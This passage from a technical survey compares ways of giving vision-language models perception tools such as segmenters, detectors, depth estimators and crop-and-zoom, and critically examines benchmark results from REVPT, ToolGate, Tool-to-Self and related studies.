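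This explanation is plausible, and it fits the careless edges that Seg-Zero reported in the same datasets. But it is still a hypothesis about the gap between the agent and trained models, and it can't explain all of the agent's errors. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B as the VLM, the agent scored 59.4 on the same images. Switching to Gemini 2.5 Pro added 16 points, even though the segmenter still had no exposure to the annotators' habits, so much of the smaller model's shortfall came from poor phrases or mask choices.

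The 7B agent also had a low cIoU on ReasonSeg's validation set. Its gIoU there was 62.2, almost the same as Seg-Zero's 62.6, but its cIoU was 49.1, against a published 62.0 for Seg-Zero. SAM-R1 reports being unable to reproduce that 62.0. Since cIoU gives more weight to large objects, some of the agent's errors probably involved large areas. Such errors are easy to make when selecting whole masks, because choosing the wrong mask number replaces one complete object with another.

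Carion and colleagues give an example of a wrong choice by the 72B agent. The request is for a black object "that protects you from the rain", held by a person in jeans. The VLM correctly infers that this is an umbrella and sends SAM 3 the phrase "black umbrella". SAM 3 returns the right mask among others, but the VLM selects the wrong one. In the formula p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀ from the first section, this is a failure of r₁, and a better segmenter wouldn't have helped, because the vision model's output was correct and the VLM misused it. The VLM had to match each umbrella to the person holding it and check that person's clothes, so the last step of its reasoning also required perception.

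### SAM3-I: teaching the segmenter to follow instructions

In *SAM3-I* (December 2025), Li, Feng and colleagues drop the loop and the external VLM. They argue that reducing a detailed request to a short phrase discards the information that identifies the target, so they train SAM 3 to produce the mask from the whole request in one pass.

Li and colleagues freeze the original SAM 3 weights and insert small trainable modules, called adapters, into the model's text encoder and detector. The first set of adapters learns from "simple" instructions, which name the object and add conditions, such as a bicycle with a black basket near a sleeping dog. The second set builds on the first and learns from "complex" instructions, which describe the object without naming it, such as the means of transport parked beside the dog. A final stage trains both sets together. One of its losses pulls together the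 internal representations of simple and complex instructions that refer to the same object, and pushes apart those that refer to different objects.

On complex instructions, gIoU rose with each training stage, from 32.9 after the first to 45.9 after the second and 49.0 after the third.

| | SAM 3 Agent with Qwen3-VL-8B | SAM3-I |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.8 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Passes per request | Several | One |
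| HMPL-Instruct, simple instructions (gIoU) | 28.4 | 59.7 |
| HMPL-Instruct, complex instructions (gIoU) | 26.4 | 49.0 |
| RefCOCO (gIoU) | 71.1 | 76.3 |
| Ref-ZOM (gIoU) | 65.0 | 73.6 |

The large gaps on HMPL-Instruct overstate SAM3-I's advantage over the agent. Li and colleagues built that dataset themselves and trained SAM3-I on its training images, while the agent had no training on it. They also limited the agent to three rounds of checking, while Meta's version allows up to 60 steps. On RefCOCO and Ref-ZOM, two existing tests that use direct descriptions, SAM3-I led by 5.2 and 8.6 points.

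The low HMPL-Instruct scores may also be due more to SAM 3 than to the agent's reasoning. Many of the targets are parts of objects, and SAM 3 scored only 29.5 on those even when Li and colleagues gave it the dataset's own short phrases. In one example, the request is for a black pipe with a chrome exhaust tip, and the agent outlines the whole motorcycle. Checking cannot recover the pipe if SAM 3 never produces a mask for it. SAM3-I can segment the pipe because its training changes how the segmenter responds. It scored 47.2 on parts, compared with 20.7 for the agent.

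The tradeoff is that SAM3-I has no intermediate phrase or selection step to inspect. When the agent chose the wrong umbrella, Carion and colleagues could see from its record that the phrase was right and the correct mask was available, so the error was in the selection.

*InstructSAM* (2026) also replaces the agent's loop with a single model. It reports that its 2B version took 1.1 seconds, compared with 29.6 seconds for SAM 3 Agent with Qwen3-VL-2B.

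## Training a model to call vision tools, in REVPT

The VLM in SAM 3 Agent isn't trained in when to call its tools or how to read their results, and relies instead on instructions in its prompt. REVPT, from September 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train a VLM to do both. This training can also improve the VLM's own perception and reasoning, so a higher score afterwards doesn't by itself mean that the tools helped. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with a model trained similarly without tools.

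### Four tools and two stages of training

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools*, gave the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL four tools.

| Tool | What the VLM supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | A phrase, such as "mug" | The picture with boxes drawn on it, plus coordinates and confidence scores as text |
| Zoom | The corners of a region and a magnification | An enlarged crop |
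| Edge detection | Nothing | A map of outlines |
| Depth estimation | Nothing | A coloured depth map |

Only the detector returns measurements as text. The other tools return images that the VLM has to interpret, and Janjua and colleagues found that images of this kind hardly helped VLMs on average. The model has up to five turns, and in each one it reasons in words, then either calls a tool or answers. Zhou and colleagues also tried tools that rotate the image or draw lines on it, but the models rarely used them.

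In the first stage, GPT-4.1 answered questions using the tools, and its prompt encouraged it to call them often. Zhou and colleagues kept 1,500 traces that led to correct answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on them. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 20,000 multiple-choice questions. An answer earned +1 if it was correct and in the required format, and −1 otherwise.

REVPT uses GRPO, as Seg-Zero does, and samples eight answers per question. An answer's advantage is again its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, or Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ. Suppose the question is whether the red mug is closer to the camera than the laptop, and the group has only four answers, with a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87.

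| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the depth tool, answers correctly | +1 | +0.58 |
| Answers directly and correctly | +1 | +0.58 |
| Answers directly and correctly | +1 | +0.58 |
| Calls the depth tool, misreads the map, answers wrongly | −1 | −1.73 |

If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had got wrong, since these were more likely to produce both right and wrong answers.

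The reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer. In one published example, the model runs edge detection, writes that the fork is further to the right than the bottle, but concludes that the bottle is to the right of the fork. The conclusion is correct, so a trace like this would earn the full reward in training.

### Why the model stopped calling tools

Zhou and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning without any example traces, and the model called tools less and less during training. They suggest this happened because the model could often answer without a tool and had seen few processed images, such as depth maps, in its earlier training. The four sampled answers above show how tool use can decline. A correct direct answer gets the same reward as a correct answer with a tool, while an answer that misreads a depth map is penalised. In that group, training makes both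 direct answers more likely, but the penalty for the failed tool call outweighs the benefit of the successful one.

The 1,500 traces gave the model enough practice to keep making some tool calls during reinforcement learning, although calls to the detector and the edge tool still fell considerably.

Example traces don't always prevent the collapse. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 tool traces before reinforcement learning, but the model still stopped calling tools entirely by step 300. A second version, which received a line of placeholder text instead of each image a tool returned, kept calling tools at a rate of about 75%. The returned images may therefore have caused the first version to stop calling tools. Shao and colleagues note that others have trained such models stably with more varied examples.

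The kind of training example also matters. *ToolVision* (2026) first trained one model on ordinary traces distilled from another model, then applied reinforcement learning. On three high-resolution image benchmarks, the resulting model used detection to guide its cropping on at most 0.5% of questions. It also scored lower on seven of eight accuracy benchmarks than a model first trained on traces matched to its own abilities.

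### Tools compared with training alone

The text-only baseline in REVPT is trained with similar reinforcement learning but has no tools. The table gives accuracy on five of the eight benchmarks and the average over all eight that Zhou and colleagues published.

| Model | CV-Bench | BLINK | BLINK-Hard | MMVP | MathVista | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 72.55 | 64.34 | 41.67 | 62.67 | 61.20 | 58.98 |
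| 3B, text-only training | 72.90 | 60.66 | 51.61 | 69.00 | 54.95 | 60.60 |
| 3B, REVPT | 81.20 | 72.35 | 60.48 | 68.70 | 57.90 | 65.67 |
| 7B, original | 74.41 | 80.41 | 50.00 | 74.00 | 68.10 | 68.23 |
| 7B, text-only training | 83.32 | 75.87 | 61.00 | 75.33 | 63.20 | 69.38 |
| 7B, REVPT | 84.23 | 73.64 | 62.37 | 72.00 | 66.00 | 69.42 |

REVPT leads the text-only model by 5.07 points at 3B but by only 0.04 at 7B. The published table lists REVPT's average gain over the original 7B model as 5.73 points, but the averages, 69.42 and 68.23, differ by only 1.19. Recalculating the 7B averages from the eight scores gives 69.68 for REVPT and 69.96 for the text-only model, so it is uncertain which of them scores higher. At 3B, the recalculated averages still put REVPT ahead, at 65.84 against 60.61.

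On CV-Bench, which tests counting, depth and spatial relations, REVPT improved the 7B model by 9.82 points, a result Zhou and colleagues highlight, but text-only training accounts for 8.91 of those points. REVPT improved the 3B model by 8.65 points, while text-only training added almost nothing.

The 3B comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the text-only baseline starts reinforcement learning without first training on example traces. Some of REVPT's lead could therefore come from imitating GPT-4.1. But the 3B model averaged only 60.1 after training on the traces alone, so imitation by itself can't explain the lead.

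Zhou and colleagues suggest that tools compensate for weak perception in small models and help less at moderate sizes, but may become valuable again in the most advanced models, which can write their own tools as code. Two model sizes are weak evidence for this pattern, but the smaller benefit at 7B fits the condition for separation in the first section, because tools must be more accurate to help when the baseline b is higher.

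### Removing one tool at a time

Zhou and colleagues also retrained the 3B model without its detector or without its depth estimator.

| Version of the 3B model | CV-Bench | BLINK counting | BLINK depth | BLINK relations | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 81.58 | 60.83 | 75.81 | 81.12 | 70.33 |
| No detector | 78.62 | 55.83 | 69.35 | 84.62 | 63.33 |
| No depth estimator | 80.40 | 60.00 | 70.16 | 76.22 | 63.67 |
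| All tools, example traces only | 76.99 | 59.17 | 73.39 | 74.83 | 51.00 |

Removing the detector lowered counting by 5 points and MMVP by 7. (The accompanying text gives the MMVP drop as 12.33 and assigns the 5-point drop to relations, where the score rose.) Removing the depth estimator lowered depth accuracy by about 6 points. So the tools helped with the tasks they were meant for. But skipping reinforcement learning lowered CV-Bench and MMVP scores more than removing either tool. On MMVP, both versions missing a tool scored well below the text-only model's 69.00, which suggests that learning to use an incomplete set of tools can be worse than learning to use none.

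Zhou and colleagues write that the tools "often hinder rather than enhance model performance". In one case, the detector labelled a mattress as a pillow, which led the model to miscount. In another, the detector correctly found three pictures on a wall, and the model agreed that there were three but then chose the answer option for two. The ToolGate experiments measure how often individual tool calls do this kind of harm.

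### Where tools add more

The size of the benefit depends on what the tools can measure. In *SpaceTools*, Chen, Uy and colleagues (2025) started from the same 3B model as REVPT but gave it tools suited to robotics, including ones that point to a described location, estimate depth and fit 3D boxes to objects. They also trained the model without tools on the same 8,000 questions.

| Test | Reinforcement learning without tools | SpaceTools |
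|---|---|---|
| RoboSpatial (relations and free space in homes) | 54.00 | 70.00 |
| RefSpatial (pointing to described places) | 23.10 | 53.07 |
| Estimating an object's position and orientation in 3D | 12.00 | 34.37 |
| Choosing how to grip an object | 38.79 | 43.06 |

The gains on RoboSpatial, RefSpatial and 3D position are much larger than REVPT's average lead of 5.07 points at 3B, while the gain on gripping is slightly smaller. The 3D result is the most convincing because a VLM cannot easily work out the corners of a box in space, whereas a depth estimator and a box-fitting program can compute them. The RefSpatial result is harder to interpret because one of the pointing tools, RoboRefer, is itself a VLM trained for spatial questions, and an 8B version on its own scored 48.37 on RefSpatial. Much of that gain may therefore come from passing the question to a better model.

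Training also depended heavily on example traces. Three-quarters of them came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 using all the tools, and the rest from a model that had learned by reinforcement learning to use only the pointing tool. Leaving out either source lowered the average over RoboSpatial, RefSpatial and 3D position from 52.48 to about 42, while leaving out the final round of reinforcement learning lowered it only to 50.99. The model trained without tools didn't learn from these traces, so comparing it with the tool-trained model also captures some benefit from imitation.

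### Splitting the gains from crop-and-zoom training

REVPT compares separately trained models. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tested the same model with and without its tool throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to use a single tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture, and evaluated 21 checkpoints on six benchmarks of fine visual detail.

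Let A_tool(t) be accuracy at checkpoint t when the tool is available, A_free(t) the accuracy of the same checkpoint without it, and G(t) the gap between them. Then

A_tool(t) − A_tool(0) = [A_free(t) − A_free(0)] + [G(t) − G(0)].

The first bracket is the intrinsic change, in what the model can do alone. The second is the tool-induced change. If accuracy without the tool rises from 50% to 60% and accuracy with it rises from 48% to 61%, the total gain is 13 points, of which 10 are intrinsic and 3 are tool-induced. To summarise a whole training run, Ma and colleagues add up the absolute size of each part over all checkpoints and compute

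tool share = tool-induced total / (tool-induced total + intrinsic total).

The tool share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, so intrinsic changes made up more than 70% in both. The formula uses absolute sizes, so a share of 0.22 doesn't mean the tool contributed 22% of Qwen3-VL's improvement. Qwen3-VL had already learned to use this tool before the experiment. The gap between its accuracy with and without the tool shrank during training because accuracy without the tool rose faster.

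Ma and colleagues then looked at which answers changed when the tool was available. Calls that corrected wrong answers became more common early in Qwen2.5-VL's training and then levelled off, and in Qwen3-VL they declined. The harm from the tool kept falling in both models. Qwen3-VL made fewer calls that turned a right answer wrong, and the tool's instructions in the prompt interfered less with Qwen2.5-VL's answers. When the prompt described the tool but forbade its use, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL.

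Qwen2.5-VL got 370 questions on three of the benchmarks wrong from start to finish, with or without the tool. It didn't call the tool on 271 of them, and human reviewers who checked a sample of 100 of these judged that it should have done so on 82. When it did call the tool, it chose the wrong region about half the time.

Ma and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning with no tool. Tested without tools, these models scored 64.4% (Qwen2.5-VL) and 67.8% (Qwen3-VL), compared with 63.6% and 68.1% for the models trained with the tool. This agrees with REVPT's 7B result, where most of the improvement needed no tools. But cropping only magnifies pixels from the original image, so the finding may not extend to a depth estimator or a specialist detector, which add a computation the VLM may be unable to do.

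Other crop-and-zoom models vary widely in how much they benefit from their tools. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six of them with and without tools. DeepEyes gained nothing on V*, a benchmark of small details in large photographs, while Mini-o3 gained 5.5 points there and 21.3 on the harder VisualProbe. The researchers then replaced every crop with a random one from elsewhere in the same picture. On V*, DeepEyes scored 83.8% with random crops and 83.3% with the real ones, so it was not relying on what the crops showed. Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. Part of this fall came from Mini-o3 repeatedly requesting a better crop, which used up its call limit in 85% of runs, but its accuracy stayed well below normal even when the researchers forced a final answer.

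Shao and colleagues argue that the useful part of a tool call is the text the model writes about where to look and what for, before any image comes back. After fine-tuning, their version with placeholders instead of real crops averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, and the version with real crops averaged 69.8%. Both scored below the original Qwen2.5-VL, which averaged 73.9% when it answered directly, so this comparison can't establish what makes a successful tool call work.

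### Training perception inside the model

If most of the gain is intrinsic, it may be better to train the VLM's own perception directly. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *From Seeing to Thinking*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine wrong answers from Qwen3-VL-8B on three visual-mathematics datasets, and it attributed 86.9% of them to perception errors. Human reviewers agreed with 33 of 40 of its judgements. In one example, a model matches a side of length 73 to the wrong angle of a triangle and repeats the mistake when it checks the picture again. Longer reasoning doesn't fix this, but a detector of everyday objects probably wouldn't either.

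To train perception, Wu and colleagues took 15,000 photographs with detailed captions and had a language model write questions from the captions. They kept a question only if a VLM answered it correctly from the caption and incorrectly from the photograph. For the desk, a caption might mention a red mug to the left of the laptop. If the VLM can identify the mug on the left from the caption but not from the photograph, the problem is in perception. Reinforcement learning then had three stages: perception, mathematics in text, and reasoning about images. For comparison, they also trained a "merged" version on all the data at once for the same number of steps.

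| | Original | Merged | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average of eight benchmarks | 56.68 | 58.34 | 59.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, average of eight benchmarks | 62.19 | 64.67 | 65.77 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, perception errors in 3,044 answers | 857 | 805 | 781 |

The staged version of Qwen3-VL-8B also produced 20.8% shorter reasoning than the merged version on the validation set. Reversing the order of the stages lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on visual mathematics from 42.3% to 37.7%. Swapping only the first two stages made little difference, so perception seems to need training before visual reasoning but not necessarily before everything else.

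The evidence for training in stages is weaker than it appears in the table, because Wu and colleagues trained the vision encoder in the staged version and froze it in the merged one. For a method aimed at perception, that difference could matter as much as the order of the data. Although perception errors fell, 781 of the original 857 remained. Wu and colleagues did not test whether tools would have removed more.

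### Withdrawing the tools during training

*Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) combines the two approaches by using specialist models as teachers and then removing them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a text reader, a program that turns charts into tables, and Grounding DINO with cropping. They started with questions that the model got wrong alone but right when given a tool's output. From these they built 10,000 examples, which taught the model both to call the tools and to predict their output.

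Reinforcement learning followed for 600 steps. At first every tool call ran. The probability that a call would run then fell steadily to zero over the first 500 steps, so at step 250 about half of the calls ran. When a call didn't run, the model had to write the result it expected and continue from there. The real tool still ran out of the model's sight, and the reward included the similarity between the two results:

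reward = answer score + 0.5 × similarity.

If a correct answer scores 1 and the model's predicted boxes for the mugs have a similarity of 0.8 to Grounding DINO's, the reward is 1.4. The model also learned to match the word-by-word predictions of a copy of itself that was given the tool's real output, but only when the copy reached the right answer.

Without any tools at test time, the model averaged 74.3 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 70.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point. It also ran 3.6 times as fast as it did with tools. Removing the similarity reward lowered the average to 73.0, and cutting off the tools abruptly at step 250 lowered it to 72.5. Like Visual Program Distillation, Tool-to-Self still needs specialist models for training, so these results don't show that a VLM could have learned as much without them.

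Cui and colleagues also investigated which of the tools' skills a VLM can learn itself. They shrank each image to the resolution the VLM's encoder receives, scaled it back up and ran the tool on the result. If the tool's output still led to the right answer, the necessary detail had survived and the VLM lacked only the ability to use it. Otherwise, shrinking the image had removed that detail. The first section made the same distinction between information that is present but unused and information that the encoder loses.

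Ordinary training with tools taught the VLM to answer some questions of the first kind without calling tools. By the end of training, it solved 14% of those that a model trained without tools still failed, but only about 2% of the second kind. Tool-to-Self raised the 14% to 42%. Questions of the second kind became almost as learnable as the first when Cui and colleagues increased the image resolution, which confirms that the missing detail was the obstacle.

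Models that keep their tools still lead on some tests that depend on fine detail. On V*, Mini-o3 scored 88.2 and Tool-to-Self scored 85.2. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.2 and Tool-to-Self scored 81.2. A tool that works on the full-resolution image can recover small print that the VLM never receives.

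## When tool outputs help and when they mislead, in the ToolGate experiments

REVPT's published failures show that tools can mislead a model, but single cases don't show how often. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this by asking an agent for its best answer just before and just after each tool call. They then built a small classifier, the gate, to decide whether a proposed call should run.

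### The answer before and after each call

The agent is Qwen3-VL-30B, used without further training. Like REVPT's model, it alternates between reasoning and tool calls until it answers. Its tools are SAM 2, a depth estimator, a text reader, a cropping tool, Grounding DINO and a variant of Grounding DINO for small objects. Grounding DINO returns boxes drawn on the picture and their coordinates, SAM 2 returns masks laid over the picture, and the depth estimator returns a heatmap. The five benchmarks contain 6,348 questions, mostly about details in large photographs.

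Before and after every tool call, Liu and colleagues told the agent to choose one option letter based on what it knew so far, and recorded the letter it gave the highest probability. These probes didn't affect the agent's actual run. Suppose the question is how many mugs are on the desk, and the agent correctly picks the letter for two. If the detector then misses a mug and the agent switches to the letter for one, the call has caused a harmful flip.

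Of 15,782 tool calls, 11.8% corrected a wrong answer, 9.9% made a correct answer wrong, and 78.3% did not change whether the answer was correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agent is poor at choosing which calls to make.

The first two percentages make helpful and harmful flips look more evenly matched than they are, because a call can repair only a wrong answer and break only a right one. If, for illustration, 65% of calls started from a right answer, calls would break 15% of right answers and repair 34% of wrong ones. Over many calls, the small difference also added up to about 300 more helpful flips than harmful ones, or nearly 5 for every 100 questions, although answers can also change between calls.

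The probe captures only the immediate effect of a call, so the 78.3% isn't the share of calls that were useless. If the detector finds a distant mug, and the agent then crops that region and sees that the mug is full, the probe attributes the change to the crop and records no change for the detection. Later reasoning can also reverse a flip. And the agent has to name its letter without first reasoning about the new output.

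A flip doesn't prove that the content of the output caused it, either. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, test this for agents that crop and zoom. For multiple-choice questions, they compute the probability U that the model gives the right option when it answers at once, after the real crop, and after random crops of the same size from the same picture. Then

D = U(real crop) − U(answer at once)

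E = U(real crop) − average U(random crops).

D measures whether making the call helped, and E measures whether the returned pixels helped. If U is 0.50 when the model answers immediately, 0.70 after the real crop and 0.68 after random ones, then D is 0.20 but E is only 0.02, because random crops helped almost as much as the real one. Peng and colleagues call a crop spurious unless both values exceed a small margin. Averaged over three benchmarks, 47% to 84% of the calls by the published agents they tested were spurious. The test is harder to apply to a detector, because a list of boxes has no obvious random equivalent.

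### Believing a wrong output

Liu and colleagues suspected that some harmful flips come from over-trust, in which the agent gives a tool's output more weight than the image. They had a VLM check 1,000 sampled calls, and it classified 802 of the outputs as verifiable against the image. In 309 of these, the output was wrong and the agent's answer before the call was right. The agent then switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these 309 cases (13.9%).

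The labels are noisy. When Liu and colleagues ran the checking VLM twice, the two runs disagreed on 35% of calls about whether the output was verifiable or correct. There is also no equivalent figure for correct outputs to compare with the 13.9%. Across all 15,782 calls, regardless of output quality, at least 11% of right answers flipped to wrong, or 15% under the illustrative assumption above. So wrong outputs may have been no more harmful than average. Correct outputs can also do harm, since harmful flips occurred even with correct masks in the Mask-Evidence MedVQA experiments.

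A second experiment isolates over-trust better. Liu and colleagues took photographs from Visual Genome, a dataset with labelled objects, and chose objects that were definitely present. They replaced a real detector's output with a message saying either that the detector had found the object with high confidence or that it had found nothing. They then asked whether the object was visible and recorded the probability of "yes".

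| Instructions to the model | True message | False "not detected" message |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.993 | 0.142 |
| Distrust tools that contradict the picture | 0.991 | 0.461 |

Even with the sceptical instructions, the model was more likely than not to deny an object in plain view. Some deference to a detector is reasonable, but this much would be justified only if the detector almost never missed a visible object. Suppose a model is 95% sure that it can see a mug. A "not detected" message should lower that to 14% only if the detector misses fewer than one in 100 visible mugs.

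The false message contradicts the picture on the point in question, so it is a harsher test than most real errors. But it closely resembles an ordinary missed detection, such as the missed cup that made a ViperGPT program answer "no".

Text-based agents have a similar weakness. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six language models on multi-step tasks with deliberately broken tools. The agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. A detector that misses a mug returns a valid list of the other mugs rather than an error, so its failure is of the kind that agents are worse at noticing.

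### Deciding before the tool runs

Since a warning only partly restored the model's belief, Liu and colleagues tried to keep bad outputs from reaching it at all. Ideally, the gate would compute the value of information for each proposed call:

VoI = Pr(final answer right | run the call) − Pr(final answer right | skip it).

If running the detector gives an 80% chance of a correct final answer and skipping it gives 70%, the call's value is 0.10. Nobody can observe this difference directly in a recorded run, because the agent either made the call or skipped it.

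The gate learns from a simpler label. A call is positive only if the answer was wrong before it, correct after it, and correct at the end of the run. All other calls are negative, including those that helped later or made the agent more confident in a correct answer. Harmful calls get the same label as useless but harmless ones, so the gate learns to predict benefit but not harm.

The gate receives the question, the earlier reasoning and tool outputs, and the pending call, all as shortened text, but not the image. A small frozen language model converts this text into 384 numbers. Nine simpler features record how far the run has gone, whether this is the first call, whether the agent has used the same tool before, and which of the six tools it is calling. Logistic regression combines the 384 numbers and nine features into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.5, the gate skips the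 call and sends the agent a fixed message saying so. The decision takes less than 10 milliseconds on one processor core.

The table compares agents with and without the gate. Token cost covers the agent's own text and the tool outputs.

| Agent | Gate trained on | Average accuracy | Token cost | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | No gate | 70.83 | 100% | 2.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | A different dataset | 71.15 | 64% | 1.00 |
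| Qwen3-VL-30B | The test benchmarks | 72.48 | 67% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | No gate | 75.22 | 100% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Six different datasets | 75.30 | 69% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | The test benchmarks | 73.90 | 63% | Not given |

The savings are convincing, but the 1.65-point gain for the 30B model is less so. The number of recorded runs used to train that gate equals the full size of three of the test benchmarks and nearly all of a fourth, so the gate seems to have been trained on runs of the same questions it was later tested on. The gate trained on a different dataset provides a fairer test, and it gained only 0.32 points. With the larger model, training the gate on the test benchmarks lowered accuracy.

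When Liu and colleagues had the 30B model judge and report whether each tool was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question and its accuracy fell to 60.0%, compared with 70.8% for the ordinary agent. Telling the agent to use tools sparingly reduced calls only to 2.40 per question and left accuracy at 69.8%. The instruction lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on V*, where the questions are about small details, but raised it by 2.8 points on HR-Bench-8K, which has the largest photographs.

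A gate given only the name of the proposed tool did nearly as well as the full gate. The agent scored 70.83 without a gate, 72.14 with the name-only gate, and 72.48 with the full gate. With a gate given only the text of the run, it scored 70.69, slightly worse than with no gate. So the agent may overuse particular tools whatever the question, and a fixed rule about those tools could provide much of the benefit.

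The gate isn't very good at judging individual calls. Given a random positive call and a random negative call, the full version scores the positive one higher about 66% of the time, and the version that uses only the tool's name does so about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a weak predictor can still help if some tools do more harm than good, or if this agent does better with fewer calls. Skipping the same number of calls at random would help separate these explanations.

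### Against the same model without tools

Liu and colleagues did not report a run without tools. Their baseline is always the agent that runs every call, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the tools raise accuracy overall. The score without tools would be b in the break-even condition from the first section.

Making the gate stricter approximates running the agent without tools. With the threshold raised to 0.7, the 30B agent made 0.31 calls per question and scored 71.47, slightly above the agent that ran every call. The 235B agent made 0.05 calls per question and scored 74.37, slightly below. This suggests that the tools added little on these benchmarks. The approximation is imperfect, though, because the tool descriptions stay in the prompt, and Ma and colleagues found that these can lower accuracy even if the model never uses the tool.

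Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, using two agents that write code to edit images and calculate. For each question on which an agent called a tool, they compared its final answer with the one it gave when forbidden to use tools.

| Result | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
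| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

For both agents, repairs and damage almost cancelled out. Guo and colleagues also trained a similar model without tools. At least one of the two tool-free versions solved 93.2% of the problems DeepEyesV2 had solved with tools, and 96.0% of Thyme's. This test is somewhat lenient because the tool-free side gets two chances at each problem. Like Ma and colleagues' results for a cropping tool, these results may not extend to detectors and depth estimators.

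Cropping alone can still help a good deal. In *R²*, Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B a crop-and-zoom tool, which raised its average over seven benchmarks from 57.15% to 63.31%. Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks of fine visual detail and fell by about two points on each of the two general ones.

To find out which questions accounted for this, Zhao and colleagues ran each one five times with the tool and five times without. They called a question "tool-beneficial" if the model got it right at least four times with the tool and at most twice without, and "tool-harmful" if the model got it right at least four times without the tool and at most twice with it. Both labels also required the model to have used the tool in at least three runs.

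By this standard, about 4.6% of all questions were beneficial and 2.8% were harmful. On the harmful ones, giving the model the tool cut accuracy from 88.55% to 36.14%. This drop follows largely from the definition, since Zhao and colleagues selected these questions because the same model did badly on them with the tool. The strict definition also misses smaller benefits. V* contained no tool-beneficial questions, yet accuracy there rose from 74.87% to 84.29%.

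Zhao and colleagues then trained the model to reach correct answers with fewer redundant crops. They judged a crop redundant if replacing it with random crops barely changed the probabilities of the model's next words. Overall accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning (68.13% against 67.98%), but accuracy on the harmful questions rose from 47.59% to 61.45%. Unlike ToolGate, this method changes the VLM itself, so the model needs no external gate when it answers.

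### When tools clearly help, and why they still fail

*OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for tools because it has a broad set of them and a tool-free baseline for every model. It combines SAM 3 or Grounding DINO with depth estimation, text reading, web search and other tools. The system keeps every mask and depth map in memory under a name, so a coding tool can use them in later calculations. For example, the coding tool can find how far away a mug is by averaging the depth values inside the mug's mask.

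Across 22 benchmarks, this raised the average score of the models tested by 9.7 to 12.6 points. Some of the improvement comes from web search, which supplies facts that aren't in the images. The table gives accuracy on four tests that depend mainly on the image, and average precision on FSCD-LVIS, where the model must draw a box around every object of one kind in a crowded scene.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B alone | With tools | GPT-6 Astra alone | With tools |
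|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountQA (counting in cluttered scenes) | 32.0 | 48.6 | 82.0 | 86.4 |
| FSC-147 (counting, often dozens of objects) | 15.3 | 37.7 | 44.0 | 46.1 |
| FSCD-LVIS (boxes around every object) | 1.5 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 36.0 |
| FREAK-VQA (pictures that defy common sense) | 44.7 | 37.1 | 63.2 | 73.3 |
| ERQA (spatial reasoning for robots) | 44.0 | 43.0 | 76.5 | 81.3 |

Tools improved counting far more for the small model than for GPT-6 Astra, probably because GPT-6 Astra already counts much better without them. Both models improved greatly when the answer was a set of boxes. On FREAK-VQA and ERQA, the tools helped GPT-6 Astra but hurt the small model. These tests require more interpretation of the tool outputs, so a model that interprets them poorly may do better without the tools.

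How the tools and their outputs are presented to the model also matters. When Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B raw access to the tools, its average score on general visual questions fell from 57.97 to 52.41. Clearer tool instructions and readable summaries of the outputs raised it to 56.05, and the full system, which adds a memory for images and data, reached 59.81. This agrees with the Perception Programs experiments, in which the same kind of information was much more useful as text than as a coloured map.

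To find out what still went wrong, Zhou and colleagues used another model, Kimi K3, to label the main cause of each of 9,893 failed runs by Qwen3-VL-8B. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 92 of 100 sampled runs. On counting and detection, 75% of failures came from wrong tool outputs, especially missed or merged objects in images with more than 25 objects. On tasks that needed web search, the most common cause, at 49%, was the agent not calling a tool it needed. In each group of benchmarks, only 3% to 8% of failures happened mainly because the agent ignored or couldn't use correct outputs.

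An agent can make unnecessary calls and still omit necessary ones, so the omitted calls in the OpenVLHarness analysis are consistent with the excess calls in ToolGate. ToolGate covers every call on questions that an agent can often answer from the image, while the OpenVLHarness analysis covers only failures, many of them on questions that require outside information.

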